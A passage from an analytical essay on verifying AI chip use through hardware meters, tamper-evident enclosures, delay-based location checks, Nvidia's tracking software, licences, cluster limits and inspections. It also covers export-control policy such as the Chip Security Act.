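If the chips passed on only a running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log prevents this double counting. For a million chips, the log is about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes chips normally exchange.

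A prover could try to hide earlier work by feeding the results of one training run into the next as "training data". The interlock would therefore record a digital fingerprint of everything that enters from outside. An auditor could later inspect the data that matches the fingerprint, or the rules could require that the data had existed for three months before use. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if the devices stop every run at 10^26 FLOP, reaching 10^27 by chaining runs together would take at least 30 months.

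The scheme has an important gap, because Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock already has a correct count of its own chip's operations, taken from performance counters, the programs sent to the chip, or its power use. Verifying that count raises all the difficulties of checking a counter again. A verifier could avoid them by multiplying the chip's top speed by the time since it was switched on. For the example chip, that gives 2.6 × 10^21 operations a month, even if the chip did only 10^21. A prover well below the limit might accept having its operations overcounted by a factor of 2.6, but one close to the limit would not.

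The logs also leave out some work that the law counts. If a chip spends a week generating training text and the developer rejects all of it, the chip sends nothing to the others, so its operations never enter the model's total, although the European Commission would include them.

The enclosure needs to be tested separately. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall. Hardware also breaks down often. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, Meta had 466 interruptions, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unplanned ones. If repairs mean breaking seals, inspectors will regularly find broken seals, so the two sides would have to agree on who may open an enclosure and who watches.

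When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four security devices on the market had the top rating for tamper resistance under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best existing enclosures. They can't say how much defeating each one would cost. A verifier needs that figure most, because a prover has to open hundreds of enclosures to hide a large training run.

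The existing flexHEG prototype only measures power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a network-card version could be ready in two to four years if it proves easy to fit. Versions built into the AI chips would take roughly four to eight years to replace older chips in frontier development.

### Location verification

It is much easier to establish roughly where a chip is than how much work it has done. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

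```
Greatest distance  =  speed of light × round-trip time / 2

1 millisecond:    300,000 × 0.001 / 2  =    150 km
17 milliseconds:  300,000 × 0.017 / 2  =  2,550 km
```

The operator can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so cheating can only make the chip look further away. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical cable, which would reduce the 150 kilometres to about 100, but a careful verifier uses the larger figure because a radio link could be faster than cable.

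The time the chip takes to sign also affects the distance limit. If signing takes 10 milliseconds and the verifier counts that as travel time, the limit grows by 1,500 kilometres. The verifier should subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign, which it can measure on a chip in its own laboratory.

Enforcing export controls doesn't require locating chips very precisely. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, and a chip that answers in 5 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen.

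Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on H100 chips. It also gives an estimate of 100 to 500 servers for worldwide coverage, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million per year in total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a lower estimate of several dozen servers and under $1 million over several years. Either would be cheap compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that, according to a newspaper investigation, secretly reached China in three months.

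The method relies on the chip's signing key. Anyone who copied the key could put it on a computer next to the server and have that computer answer as if it were the chip. A smuggler would have to do this for every chip or let the chips stop answering. The method also doesn't show who is using a chip, since a customer in China can rent one in Malaysia over the internet.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

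Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software estimates location in a similar way. It collects readings from an agent, a small program that data centre operators install on their servers. In December 2025, Nvidia described the software as optional and said that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the software estimates location from the communication delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, and is said to be about as accurate as looking up an IP address. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building.

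Nvidia has since moved towards requiring the software. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the software, so that US Commerce Department auditors can verify which chips the providers have and where the chips are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

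Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the tool's location estimates. The H100 demonstration tested the general method, not Nvidia's software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the number of GPUs covered doesn't show how well the tool would catch diverted chips, and that Nvidia hasn't explained how it will check locations during audits. The tool adds attestation only for the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so for an H100 the auditor would depend on software running on the owner's server.

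An independent test wouldn't be expensive. Testers could put a few dozen chips in places known only to them, take full control of the servers, and try to make the tool report the wrong country. They should publish how often they succeeded and how often the tool misplaced a chip when nobody was interfering.

Signed replies would help inspectors detect dummy servers. US prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors such servers while the real ones went to China, though Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on this. A dummy server can't sign a fresh number with a real chip's private key, so an inspector with a list of the chips' public keys could expose it within seconds.

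The Chip Security Act would make tracking compulsory for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and by November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. Eastland says in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. An inventory system could satisfy that wording without measuring any delays.

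The industry has objected that the technology isn't ready. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the trade group TechNet called for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. Nvidia and other companies also said that tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

The bill's sponsors have mostly replied that smuggling makes it necessary. One sponsor, John Moolenaar, said that China was trying to get round the controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This doesn't answer the technical objection, but researchers who favour tracking have tried to. Transformer quotes estimates that existing chips contain the necessary key and that a rollout might take as little as six months.

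Nvidia requires customers to use its own tracking tool, which undercuts the claim that tracking is infeasible. The complaint that tracking is untested still seems fair, at least for operators who try to deceive the tool.

### Licences and cluster limits

Some proposals would have the chip enforce a rule instead of reporting on it. In one, a chip needs a signed licence to run at full speed and drops to 1 per cent of its performance when the licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features in a similar way.

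A tester can easily check the slowdown by letting a licence run out and timing a familiar program. At 1 per cent of full speed, 10,000 example chips would need more than three years to do 10^25 operations. Testers can also try to reuse an old licence, or to save up running time by leaving a chip switched off. But these tests can't show that nobody will find a way round the licence check, and a flaw in the firmware might unlock every chip of that design at once.

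Cluster limits would restrict how fast a chip can send data outside an approved group of chips. One proposal sets the limit at 1 gigabyte a second. This may be the easiest requirement to check, because a tester can measure the rate directly. However, the limit may do little to prevent training across separate groups of chips. In one decentralised training project, the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, which a chip could send in 20 seconds at the proposed limit. A model a hundred times larger would take about 33 minutes, so the limit might slow the training of the largest models, but developers keep finding ways to send less data.

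### Measures that rely less on the chip

A verifier can also gather evidence that doesn't depend on what the chip reports about itself.

A verifier can check declared work by re-running part of it, but this misses work that the prover never declared. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to narrow this gap. The hardware stores fingerprints of the chip's memory at random moments, and the prover later has to produce the matching contents and explain them. If a chip spends 5 per cent of its time on undeclared work, 59 snapshots have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from that work. The snapshots must be genuine, though, so the verifier again has to trust some hardware near the chip.

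Power meters and network monitors can sit entirely outside the chip. Their readings show whether a machine is busy and give some idea of what it is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use, network traffic and memory traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it on users who were trying to disguise their work. Even with honest users, it would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and that the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. A flag is therefore useful for deciding where to look, but it doesn't prove that a job is a training run.

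Inspection needs no new technology, and the paper rates it as deployable now. Inspectors can calculate the most compute a site could perform by counting its chips, without trusting any meter. A site with 1,000 of the example chips can do at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations a month, so it would need almost four months to reach 10^25. For this to work, the verifier has to be right about the chips' top speed and about there being no other sites. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, although a small one, or one inside a factory, would presumably be harder to spot.

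| Mechanism | What it should show | What tests can cover | Evidence so far | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip meter | Operations that a chip completed | Accuracy, overflow, resets, power cuts | Calibration of ordinary counters; no secure prototype | No hidden trigger; the signing key |
| FlexHEG with interlock | Operations that could have contributed to a model | Counting rules, guarantee processor, samples of the chip's work | Published designs; a prototype that measures power | The enclosure, each chip's own count, no other path for data |
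| Location check | A chip is within some distance of a server | Delays from known places, signing time | H100 demonstration; no known independent test of Nvidia's tool | The signing key and the servers |
| Licence | A chip without permission runs slowly | Expiry, reuse of old licences, saved-up time | A similar commercial product from Intel | No way round the check |
| Cluster limit | Chips outside a group can't exchange data quickly | The data rate | No chip with such a limit | Large training runs need fast links |
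| Re-running work | The declared work is what the chip did | Any stretch of the declared work | Bit-exact matches with Nvidia's matrix arithmetic | The prover declared everything |
| Power and network measurement | A machine was busy, and roughly with what | Accuracy of the instruments and the software | Power errors of about 5 per cent; 95 per cent accuracy with honest users | Nobody disguised the work |
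| Inspection | The declared chips are present and unaltered | Trials with planted alterations | Nuclear inspections; imaging trials on small chips | No undeclared sites |

### Who needs convincing

A domestic regulator can accept the weakest technical evidence because it can also demand documents, question employees and impose fines. A company that altered its chips would have to keep the secret among a few trusted people. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, which involved dozens of employees in cheating on emissions tests and was caught. Calibrated counters and a cloud company's billing records may well be enough for a regulator who mainly wants to know whether a developer's compute estimate is roughly right. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also recommends adapted counters for domestic use where cloud companies cooperate. If the cloud company is itself the developer,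 the regulator should add a check that the company doesn't control, such as a power meter or surprise inspections.

Smugglers may be outside an export-control agency's legal reach, but the chipmaker usually cooperates with the agency, so it can accept Nvidia's keys and firmware, which a rival state could not. The evidence for delay-based location checks is already fairly good for this purpose, provided that the agency treats it as a warning when a chip stops reporting. A smuggler can stop the reports by uninstalling Nvidia's software or keeping the chips offline, but honest customers' chips also stop reporting when they break. If 1 per cent of a provider's 10,000 chips failed in a year, the agency would have 100 chips to ask about, and could demand to see the broken ones. It would need to set penalties for customers who can't produce them. Nvidia gave no penalties for failing to comply when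 it announced its new requirement, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

When the verifier is a rival state, the prover may have designed the chips and helped design the safeguards. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could steer the enclosure's design towards one that a particular kind of laser can defeat. Attacking finished chips one at a time is slow and leaves traces, so tamper evidence is useful even against a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares tamper evidence to nuclear inspections, which aim to make cheating detectable rather than impossible. Seals don't reveal changes made to the design or at the factory, so a rival state also needs an open design and randomly chosen samples.

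The standard is higher still if the hardware has to stop a state from breaking a rule in future. A state that cheats secretly has to limit how many people know and how many chips it opens, but one that has openly left the agreement could put thousands of specialists to work on them, and a single flaw they found might let it bypass the restrictions on all the chips.

No existing chip reports its own use reliably enough to satisfy a rival state. Two rival states that wanted an agreement now could limit the number of chips at each site, let inspectors count them, and have the other side's meters measure the site's power supply. They would have to set the limit in chips instead of FLOP, and revise it whenever faster chips came out.
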